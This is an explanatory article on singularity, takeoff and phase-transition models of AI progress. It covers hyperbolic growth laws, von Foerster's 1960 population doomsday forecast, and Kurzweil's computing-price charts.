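# Singularity, takeoff and phase-transition models in forecasting AI progress

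## What singularity, takeoff and phase-transition models each claim

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly describe rapid change as a singularity, a takeoff or a phase transition. A singularity is a date at which a growth curve goes to infinity or, more loosely, a date past which nobody can foresee events. A takeoff is the passage from one level of AI capability to a much higher one, and writers disagree about how long it will last and how smooth it will be. A phase transition, a term from physics, is a change in how a whole system behaves once a steadily changing quantity passes a critical value, as when heated water boils. Mathematicians, novelists, economists and computer scientists have worked on these ideas since the 1950s, mostly without agreeing on terms.

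*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings of "singularity" alone, including a phase transition. Sandberg complained that many readers assumed every technological singularity involved an actual infinity and so dismissed the whole subject as unphysical. The meaning a forecaster has in mind determines what counts as evidence for or against the forecast.

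### Two senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, with no date or equation. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so has no limit, finite or infinite. Nobody can now tell whether either man meant it technically.

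Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, gave "singularity" its current meaning. In the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalls first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. In the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, he compared the coming of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The longer extract in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* also describes a stone wall across any clear view of the future. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge reasoned that minds better than ours would speed up progress and use some of it to make still better minds on a still shorter timescale. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought that von Neumann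 had been talking about ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

Vinge described a prediction-horizon singularity, a time beyond which the future is hard to foresee. A mathematical singularity, or blow-up, is a finite date at which the quantity in a growth model becomes infinite. Nothing in Vinge's account becomes infinite, because he wrote of "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has a finite value on every date.

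Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the term comes from black holes and has little to do with mathematics. He explains it using the event horizon, the boundary beyond which light cannot escape. This fits Vinge's magazine piece well but fits Ulam's sentence badly, since that sentence doesn't mention a black hole and both people in the conversation were mathematicians. The black hole metaphor also includes both senses of the term, because the theory gives an infinite density at the centre and the horizon around it blocks the view.

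*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Kendiukhov points out that linear growth could produce a weak singularity, but a strong one requires a particular kind of growth.

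### The growth law

Most of the mathematics in this field starts from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the pace, and the growth exponent p describes how strongly existing capability feeds back into further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1), which can fall, stay constant or rise as A increases. Ord (2026) goes through these cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but calls the exponent r, a letter that other writers on automated research use for a different quantity.

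With p below 1 it falls. At p = 0 there is no feedback and A climbs in a straight line. At p = 1/2 it climbs as the square of time, which is faster than a line and slower than an exponential. Below zero, each advance makes the next one slower. With p equal to 1 the percentage rate stays constant, which is what exponential growth means: A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level, and the doubling time never changes. With p above 1 the percentage rate keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite stretch. The curve blows up at the date

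t\* = 1 / [(p − 1) k A₀^(p − 1)]

For p = 2 the curve is a hyperbola, proportional to 1/(t\* − t).

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, compounded continuously. One keeps growing at that rate and follows the exponential e^(0.1t). The other has p = 2 and follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.1t). After two years they are still within 2.5% of each other. After five years the exponential has reached 1.65 and the hyperbola 2, and after nine years they have reached 2.46 and 10. The hyperbola becomes infinite at year 10. It takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 years the second and 1.25 years the third, while the exponential takes 6.9 years every time.

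With only the first two years of data and measurement errors of a few percent, nobody could tell which curve the data followed. The date of the singularity is just as hard to estimate early. With the same starting value and the same k, the singularity comes in year 10 if the exponent p is 2, in year 20 if it is 1.5, in year 100 if it is 1.1, and never if it is exactly 1. A modest error in estimating p can therefore move the predicted singularity by decades or eliminate it.

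A curve can also grow super-exponentially, with a percentage growth rate that keeps rising, without blowing up, meaning becoming infinite at a finite date. Kendiukhov and Ord both give the example of a quantity A that grows at a rate proportional to A times the logarithm of A, which produces a double exponential. If A starts at about 2.7 and initially grows by 10% a year, it reaches 15 after ten years, about 1,600 after twenty and some 530 million after thirty, and it remains finite at every later date. Growth rates of the form kA^p can't produce such a curve, because every exponent above 1 leads to a blow-up. A forecaster who fits a power law of this form to super-exponential growth therefore gets a singularity partly because of the choice of formula.

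The logistic curve bends the other way. It adds a ceiling K, and Sandberg writes it for knowledge in a universe that contains only so many useful facts:

dX/dt = cX(K − X)

where c is a constant. While X is small the bracket hardly changes and the growth is close to exponential. As X nears K the bracket shrinks towards zero and the curve levels off, which gives the familiar S-shape. Its steepest point comes at half the ceiling, and some authors in Sandberg's survey call that point the singularity. Set beside the other two, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 looks like this:

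| Curve | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 2.42 | Steepest in year 46, then levels off |
| Exponential | 1.105 | 1.65 | 2.46 | Doubles every 6.9 years without end |
| Hyperbola | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | Infinite in year 10 |

Early figures give almost no information about the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 increases the value in year 9 only from 2.42 to 2.46.

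Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will reach infinity; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality at some point before t\*. He thinks the model can still be useful, because a hyperbola rises so much near its end that it could cover many orders of magnitude of capability even if it fits for only a short time. This is a fair defence of using the equation to describe a period of growth, but it leaves open how long that period will last, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

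### Takeoff

To describe a takeoff properly, a forecaster has to name a starting level and a final level, then say how long the transition takes and whether it contains jumps. The levels might be capabilities, such as AI that can do a human researcher's job and AI far beyond any human, or they might be amounts of economic impact. People often leave these levels out. Barnett wrote *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) after pressing people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff and finding that they meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Some use "slow" to mean free of jumps, while others use it to mean lasting decades or even centuries.

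The speed of a takeoff and its smoothness are separate matters. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose "slow takeoff" is continuous and ends in hyperbolic growth. The hyperbola in the table has no jumps, yet it takes nine years to climb from 1 to 10, about eleven months from 10 to 100, and 33 days from 100 to 1,000. Someone who counts growth from 1 would therefore have years of warning, while someone who thinks nothing below 100 matters would have about a month.

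A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, usually measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a metric grows 10% a year, a sudden doubling is a discontinuity of about seven years. Such a jump need not begin a takeoff, since growth may return to 10% a year from the new level.

Steady progress can also look like a jump. Sandberg formalises a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In this model, human intelligence stays constant, machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below, and observers are much better at telling apart minds near their own level than minds well beneath it. If all humans fall between 95 and 100 on some scale and machines gain one point a year from zero, the machines seem hopeless for 95 years and then overtake everyone in the next five. Machine intelligence grows at a constant rate throughout, and the takeoff is a sudden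 change in what people notice and what machines can be used for.

Sandberg also asks where a takeoff would happen. One system or small group may take off while the rest of the world does not, or the whole economy may speed up together. A forecast of one kind of takeoff is poor evidence about the other.

### Phase transitions

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is varied steadily from outside, such as the temperature of a pan of water. The order parameter shows which regime the system is in, and density can serve as the order parameter for boiling water. The density hardly changes between 20 and 90°C, but it falls by a factor of about 1,600 when the water boils at 100°C under ordinary pressure.

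A random network is a cleaner example because readers can check all of it. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi analysed such networks around 1960. Suppose a network has a million nodes, with links between randomly chosen pairs. The control parameter is the average number of links per node, c, and the order parameter is the share of nodes, S, in the largest connected cluster. At c = 0.5, the largest cluster has only a few dozen nodes, so S is practically zero. For any c below 1, S approaches zero as the network grows. In the million-node network, S is about 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2.

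The figures follow from a short argument. A node lies outside the giant cluster only if every one of its links leads to another node outside. In a large random network the chance of that is e^(−cS), so that

1 − S = e^(−cS)

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. When c rises above 1, a second solution appears and grows as c increases. The way links form doesn't change at this threshold, and they can be added at a constant rate. So a phase-transition model, unlike the growth law, doesn't need accelerating input.

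The share in the network climbs steeply from zero without jumping, and at 1.01 links per node it is only about 2%. Physicists call this a continuous transition. Boiling is an abrupt, or first-order, transition because the density jumps from one value to another. The difference matters for forecasting because it affects how much warning there is. Near a continuous transition, fluctuations grow and clusters of every size appear, so someone who knows what to measure can see the threshold coming. An abrupt transition may give no such sign, and it can also come late. For example, very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until some disturbance triggers freezing, and then much of it freezes at once.

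In AI, the obvious candidate for the control parameter is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, and the order parameter is the score on some task. Researchers use the term emergent abilities for skills that seem to appear abruptly once compute passes a threshold. To turn such a threshold into a date, a forecaster also needs a growth model for compute.

The random network also shows how a singularity and a phase transition can be the same event. Below the threshold, a randomly picked node belongs on average to a cluster of 1/(1 − c) nodes. If c rises from zero by 0.1 a year, this average after t years is 1/(1 − 0.1t), the hyperbola in the table. It is 1.11 after one year, 2 after five and 10 after nine. At ten years the formula gives infinity, but it no longer applies, because it holds only when there is no giant cluster and one is starting to form. In a network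 of a million nodes, the average stays finite and departs from the hyperbola shortly before then.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales examined six long series of data on computing speed, storage and bandwidth. They rejected exponential growth in all six and found that a hyperbola often fitted better than a double exponential. In *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)* (2011), they argue that a hyperbolic trend cannot last beyond t\*, the date at which the curve goes to infinity, so the dynamics must change by then. They do not take the trend to mean that anything will become infinite.

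The argument that hyperbolic growth must break down is sound, but it doesn't establish what the change will be. The suggested causes include physical limits and the rising cost of chip factories, both of which would slow progress. The break could therefore lead to stagnation as well as to a world of superintelligent machines. What happens beyond the threshold in the random network can be calculated because the rule for adding links is known, but nobody knows the equivalent rule for technology as a whole. Sandberg similarly objects that theories in which humanity passes to a higher level of organisation, as single cells did when they joined into animals, leave the transition undefined without a detailed model of the parts.

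This reading is also hard to refute, because even a slowdown decades before the predicted date can be counted as the start of the transition. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted both population and economic output to a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as an abrupt transition to a new regime. Population growth rates had already peaked in 1970, some 80 years before that date. They attributed this to the rounding-off expected in a finite system, which may be right, and noted that 80 years is only about 4% of the period they had studied.

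### Four questions for any forecast

For any prediction built on the models above, a reader can ask what quantity it forecasts, what date or threshold it gives, what would refute it, and how it has fared so far.

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold change in the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when plotted as odds against a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed scale. An exponent p estimated on one scale may not hold on another, and the claim that AI is improving exponentially means little without a stated scale.

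A forecast of hyperbolic growth fails if the doubling times stop shrinking, which can become apparent long before t\*. A takeoff forecast fails if moving between its two levels takes much longer or shorter than stated, but this can be tested only if the forecaster stated the levels. A phase-transition forecast fails if the control parameter goes well past the threshold and the system behaves as it did before.

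Vinge's 1993 essay predicted intelligence greater than human but gave no measure for it. He was more exact about dates. He expected the technical means to exist within thirty years, by 2023, and said he would be surprised if the event itself came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what failure would look like: hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex design work needed to keep it rising. Whether the means existed by 2023 depends on how such intelligence is measured, and as of October 2026 his window for the event has about four years left. His claim that nobody can see beyond the event is harder to test because it contains no forecast to compare with what follows.

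## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

In November 1960, more than thirty years before Vinge's essay, the Austrian-American physicist and cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a population forecast in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has passed. The world has around 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), and people in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

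The three authors fitted a hyperbola to a long historical series of population figures and read off the date at which the curve becomes infinite. Later researchers have applied the same method to economic output and AI, so how it failed here is relevant to those forecasts too.

### The doomsday equation

Population models usually assume that growth slows as a population becomes crowded, which gives the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his students thought humans might be an exception, because people communicate and form coalitions. A larger population might then be better at feeding itself and fighting disease, and its growth rate would rise with its numbers. They wrote the growth rate as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants, so that

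dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the growth law dA/dt = kA^p in different notation, with p equal to 1 + 1/k. For any positive k the exponent is above 1, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date whatever the data, which could only determine when.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and chose the constants by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

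Population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The paper first describes the growth rate as only a "weak function" of population, but with k so close to 1 the two are practically proportional. Each doubling on the curve takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite.

The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster and his coauthors chose the 13th as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that their own margin of error was 5.5 years either way.

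It is less clear how seriously they meant the rest. The paper's best-known line says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports from von Foerster's archive that an earlier plan was to have humanity choke. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and takes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. But von Foerster and his co-authors defended their mathematics with spirit when critics wrote to *Science* calling the work "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Textbooks cited the equation, usually at face value, into the 1980s. It is fair to judge it as a forecast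 because so many readers used it as one.

### Thirty good years

The formula gives these populations, shown beside rounded real figures:

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

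This was a good forecast for a long time. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall's finding, in *Science* in October 2026, that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept coming out too low in the 1960s and 1970s. MacEachern dates the forecast's first trouble to about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the real population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. Both are about right, because the actual and forecast populations cross at around that time.

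The forecast failed much earlier when judged by growth rates. Cohen told DeGeurin that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, which nobody could have known then. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% a year, compared with about 1.5% on the forecast curve, so the population moved ahead of the forecast. The real rate had fallen below the curve's by the mid-1970s, but the population stayed ahead for almost another twenty years. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast sound for some thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating.

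Doubling times would have shown sooner that growth was falling behind the curve. The population took 39 years to double from 3 to 6 billion, from 1960 to 1999, compared with about 34 years on the curve. Doubling from 4 to 8 billion took 48 years, although hyperbolic growth would have made it faster than the doubling from 3 to 6 billion.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but slightly unfair to the paper, which ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half. According to SciTechDaily, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The reduction the paper called for has therefore happened, though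 mostly through families' own decisions. The population is still growing because today's large generations of young adults are having children and people are living longer.

Birchenall thinks the forecast rests on the mistaken assumption that the demographic conditions of its time were permanent. In his example, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the trends of the Neolithic, the age of early farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

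### Kapitza's phase transition

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza kept the hyperbola for the past and changed what happens near its end. In *The phenomenological theory of world population growth* (1996), he added a constant to the equation:

dN/dt = C / [(T − t)² + τ²]

Without τ, this is an ordinary hyperbola that goes to infinity at T. With τ, growth peaks at T and then slows, and the population levels off at πC/τ. Kapitza's values were 186 billion for C, 2007 for T and 42 years for τ, which give a ceiling of about 14 billion. He linked τ to the length of a human life, since population growth cannot keep speeding up on timescales much shorter than a generation.

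Demographers already called this turn the demographic transition, the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. Kapitza treated it as a phase transition in which humanity as a whole, a single system with one law of growth, changes regime within roughly a lifetime.

Kapitza's curve gives 8.8 billion people for 2026, about 6% too many, which is a respectable result after thirty years. For 2100 it gives 12 billion, while Nautilus reports a United Nations projection of about 10 billion. But by 1996 growth rates had peaked three decades earlier, and Kapitza could choose τ to fit that peak. No one could have worked out τ from the 1960 data. The comparison with physics is also loose, because Kapitza's equation contains no cause for lower fertility, such as schooling, contraception or fewer deaths in childhood. It describes the shape of the slowdown fairly well but doesn't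 explain why it happened when it did.

Johansen and Sornette took a similar view of their own singularity in 2001. They dated it to 2052, 25 years later than von Foerster's date. Only part of that shift comes from the slowdown, because they also used a different fit and different data.

A predicted singularity date tends to move later when growth is slower than expected. Refitting only the blow-up date in the 1960 formula to today's population of 8.3 billion gives a singularity in about 2049. A forecaster who refits the curve every few decades can always predict a singularity a generation away and never have to record a failed forecast.

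### Kremer and the loop between people and ideas

Von Foerster's coalitions were a suggestion, with no theory of how they raised the growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: when technology improves, population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, population then depends only on the level of technology A, and is proportional to A^(1/(1 − α)), where α is a constant between 0 and 1 that measures how much extra labour adds to output. Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of a useful idea, which everyone else can then copy, so that technology grows at a rate gN, where g is a constant. Putting the two together gives

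dN/dt = [g / (1 − α)] N²

The exponent is 2, almost exactly what the 1960 fit found. Kendiukhov notes that the model's factors can interact to produce a singularity even when no single factor would do so on its own.

Besides the long time series, Kremer compared regions separated at the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have moved ahead, and by about 1500 they did broadly have more advanced technology and denser populations. The comparison gives the theory only limited support, because there are only a handful of such regions and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

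Kremer's model also accounts for the break in the trend. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, so better technology no longer produces a proportionally larger population. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this a cancelled singularity, because the loop from people to technology and back to more people stopped working when population growth slowed. He suggests that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers, an idea that depends on the equations for AI research covered later.

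Hyperbolic population growth does not by itself confirm Kremer's mechanism. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives the same N² term from a model in which births depend on the number of possible pairs of people. Taken literally, this is implausible, since couples do not have twice as many children when the world contains twice as many potential partners. Still, coalitions, shared ideas and pairings all produce the same curve, but have different implications for what would end the growth.

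### Roodman's forecast for world output

Economic output can keep accelerating even if population doesn't. Bellina and colleagues fit both to hyperbolic curves. In their model, output grows at a rate proportional to output times population. Since population has historically followed the square root of output, this gives output a growth exponent of 1.5 and a curve proportional to 1/(t\* − t)².

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a growth law with random shocks to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces) since 10,000 BCE. A deterministic hyperbola gives a single date when output becomes infinite, but random shocks make that date vary between simulations, so Roodman reported a distribution of dates with a median of 2047. He regarded the infinity as a sign that the growth process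 is unstable and did not expect output to become infinite.

Recent history fits this model badly. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and the early 1970s and by a little over 3% a year for most of the time since, whereas in the model growth speeds up as output rises. In Roodman's equation, future growth depends only on the current level of output and the fitted constants. Fifty years of slower growth can therefore change the forecast only by slightly shifting constants that are fitted to twelve thousand years of data. If the slowdown has a lasting cause, and falling fertility is an obvious candidate, the model cannot project its effect forward and will put the blow-up too early.

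The population record makes this more worrying. The population growth rate also peaked while the totals still looked fine, and it has not returned to that peak. Output may differ, particularly if machines can replace the missing researchers, but that claim depends on a view of AI, and the historical curve provides little support for it.

### Garfinkel's objection

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that data for the distant past are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, with roughly constant growth rates in between. Robin Hanson's growth modes, covered in a later section, are a model of the second kind. The distinction matters for forecasting because a smooth hyperbola implies a specific date, whereas past jumps are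 little help in predicting when the next one will come or whether there will be one.

At the 1960 study's first data point, the year 0, its curve gives about 95 million people, while modern estimates run from roughly 170 to 400 million. For the year 1000, they run from roughly 250 to 350 million. Within those ranges, the population could have doubled over the millennium or shrunk by a third, so no one can tell whether its growth was accelerating. The 7% error that von Foerster reported measures how widely the estimates scattered around his curve, not how accurate they were.

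Defenders of steady acceleration can reply that poor data are no better evidence for jumps. Over ten thousand years, a series of jumps to ever higher growth rates is also acceleration, and Kremer's comparison of isolated regions does not rely on ancient growth rates. These points seem right, and they leave open the possibility of much faster growth in future, but they do not support a date such as 2026 or 2047, which depends on the exact shape of the curve.

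### What a blow-up date can mean

The 1960 forecast failed as a literal prediction, by far more than its margin of error can explain. Even if the blow-up is moved to 2032, the latest date in the paper's range, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026. Population could not have followed the formula anyway, because the curve would require growth of more than 25% a year by 2023. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so growth would reach only about 25% a year even if every one of them had a baby each year and nobody died.

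Von Foerster and his colleagues were confident partly because their method seemed to work well on older data. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Bellina and colleagues misread these margins of error as the time each ruler would have expected to be left before doomsday, but they are right that the fitted year moves with the last observation. The margins shrink like this only if population keeps following the same curve. They don't account for the chance that it will leave the curve, as it later did.

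Bellina and colleagues also argue that the infinity is an artefact of treating time as continuous. Real populations change by whole births, and a model that advances in steps has a finite value after every step. The earlier hyperbola starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 10. If the quantity instead adds a tenth of its square once a year, it reaches only 6.1 in year 10. It then grows to about 16,000 by year 15 and about 70 trillion by year 17, so the stepped model stays finite but still grows faster than any real population could.

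A delay has a similar effect. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies hyperbolic growth as a hypothesis about software and proves that any fixed lag in its delayed-feedback models prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, although growth can still be faster than exponential. Human populations have a long lag, since a baby takes about two decades to become a parent or an inventor.

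Kapitza, like Johansen and Sornette, preferred the remaining reading, that some change outside the model must come before the date. Growth did have to leave the hyperbola before November 2026, and it did so about sixty years early. Bellina and colleagues raise the strong objection that the equation contains none of the forces that limit growth, so its date has practically no connection with when those forces will act. The date can serve as a rough upper limit on how long the trend will last, but a gap of sixty years, most of a lifetime, made it of little use to someone making plans in 1960.

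In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress. Straight lines fitted four of them better, and only the number of papers about emergence curved towards a finite date, in 2034. He took that date as the point where his model breaks, and concluded that human attention was accelerating rather than machine progress.

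## Kurzweil's charts of accelerating change and Kelly's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading printed text aloud and recognising speech, puts the singularity in 2045. He extends the falling price of computing along a curve that stays finite and estimates when computers will be powerful enough to transform human life, whereas von Foerster took his date from the point where a curve becomes infinite. Kurzweil made the case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, replied that a singularity of this kind looks near from every point in history.

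### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law covers any evolutionary process, and he counts technology as one. Each stage produces better methods, which help create the next stage, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. Success also attracts investment, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Doubling exactly once a decade would give about 15,000 years, but he expected the doublings to speed up.

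In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he writes both loops as equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so

dW/dt = kW

This is the growth law with p = 1, an ordinary exponential. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, it multiplies k by a rising factor e^(ct), and the solution becomes a double exponential:

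W = B exp[(k/c) e^(ct)]

where B and c are constants. As shown earlier, such a curve never blows up. Kurzweil also worked through the case of p above 1, which does, and rejected it. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and he thought the data matched a double exponential.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each one follows an S-curve, and when it nears its limit, engineers move to another. Computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Denning and Lewis (2017) call this "technology jumping" in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* and agree that it sustains exponential growth. But they think such growth may be unique to computing and information technology, which is a much narrower claim than Kurzweil's.

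### From computing prices to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The horizontal axis is the calendar year, on an ordinary linear scale. The vertical axis is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, on a log scale, where each step up is a multiplication. Exponential growth would give a straight line on this chart, but the points curve upwards. The formula he fitted to them is

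S = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 0.0014 | 3 years |
| 1958 | 16 | 2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity so that he could turn trends in computing prices into dates. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶. By either estimate, $1,000 would buy the hardware equivalent of one brain in about 2023. He expected the software to follow once researchers had worked out how the brain's several hundred regions operate, which he thought would take until the mid-2020s.

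This led to Kurzweil's forecast for 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly claimed that an AI will by then be able to "do everything that any human being can do". He has also bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI will pass as human by that year. The bet has about three years left, and AI capability has risen quickly since 2024, as a later section describes. But engineers built today's leading systems by training them mainly on text and other data that people produced, not by copying brain scans. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been more accurate about the date than about the route he emphasised, although he never claimed that it was the only one.

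Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by supposing that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, the capacity of ten billion human brains, and that people would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. His own formula doesn't reach that price until 2049, a small discrepancy. His choice of a billion as the threshold matters more, because the curve doesn't change at that level. If he had chosen a million, the formula would have given 2042.

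These dates depend only slightly on the estimate for the brain but heavily on the growth rate. A $1,000 computer matches the brain in about 2017 if the brain performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and in about 2032 if it performs 10¹⁹, so a 100,000-fold difference in the estimate moves the date by only fifteen years. But if the formula's value for 2000 doubled every two years, the machine predicted for 2023 would arrive in 2044.

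The price of computing has fallen more slowly than the formula predicts. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about eight times as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that suits neural networks. Its performance per dollar is between 25 and 200 times lower than the formula predicts for 2023, which puts it roughly four to seven years behind. The formula is still a respectable extrapolation over two decades, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking as a double exponential requires.

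Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, argues that engineers could have told Kurzweil in advance that they expected the unusually fast scaling around 2000 to be temporary. Luu recalls undergraduate classes discussing the limits. A chart in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows processor clock speeds leaving their exponential trend in 2004 and falling far below the industry projection that Kurzweil had used. MIRI considers computing per dollar a reasonable measure to use instead, because manufacturers kept adding transistors and processor cores.

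### The countdown chart

The chart that Kelly criticized, "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones in biological and technological evolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive, both on log scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with long gaps between early milestones and short gaps between recent ones.

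The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the book came out. Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's case for AI, but in *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly in September 2005, he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. That implied the singularity was imminent, and he asked why Kurzweil had put it forty years away.

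An invented list of milestones, with rounded dates, shows what went wrong. Suppose one person draws the chart in 1800 and another in 2000, and each picks one milestone for every equal step along the log axis:

| Years before the chart's date | Chart drawn in 1800 | Chart drawn in 2000 | Years to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | First farms | First farms | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | Woodblock printing | Windmills | 900 |
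| 100 | Steam pump | Radio | 90 |
| 10 | Gas lighting | World Wide Web | – |

The log axis gives the last hundred years as much room as the nine thousand years before the windmill, so anyone who fills it evenly must choose milestones that cluster near the present. Both people get the same straight line. Extending it puts the next milestones at one year, then five weeks, then four days before the date of the chart. The number of milestones per year is proportional to 1/(now − t), which is the doomsday hyperbola with t\* set to the day someone happened to draw the chart.

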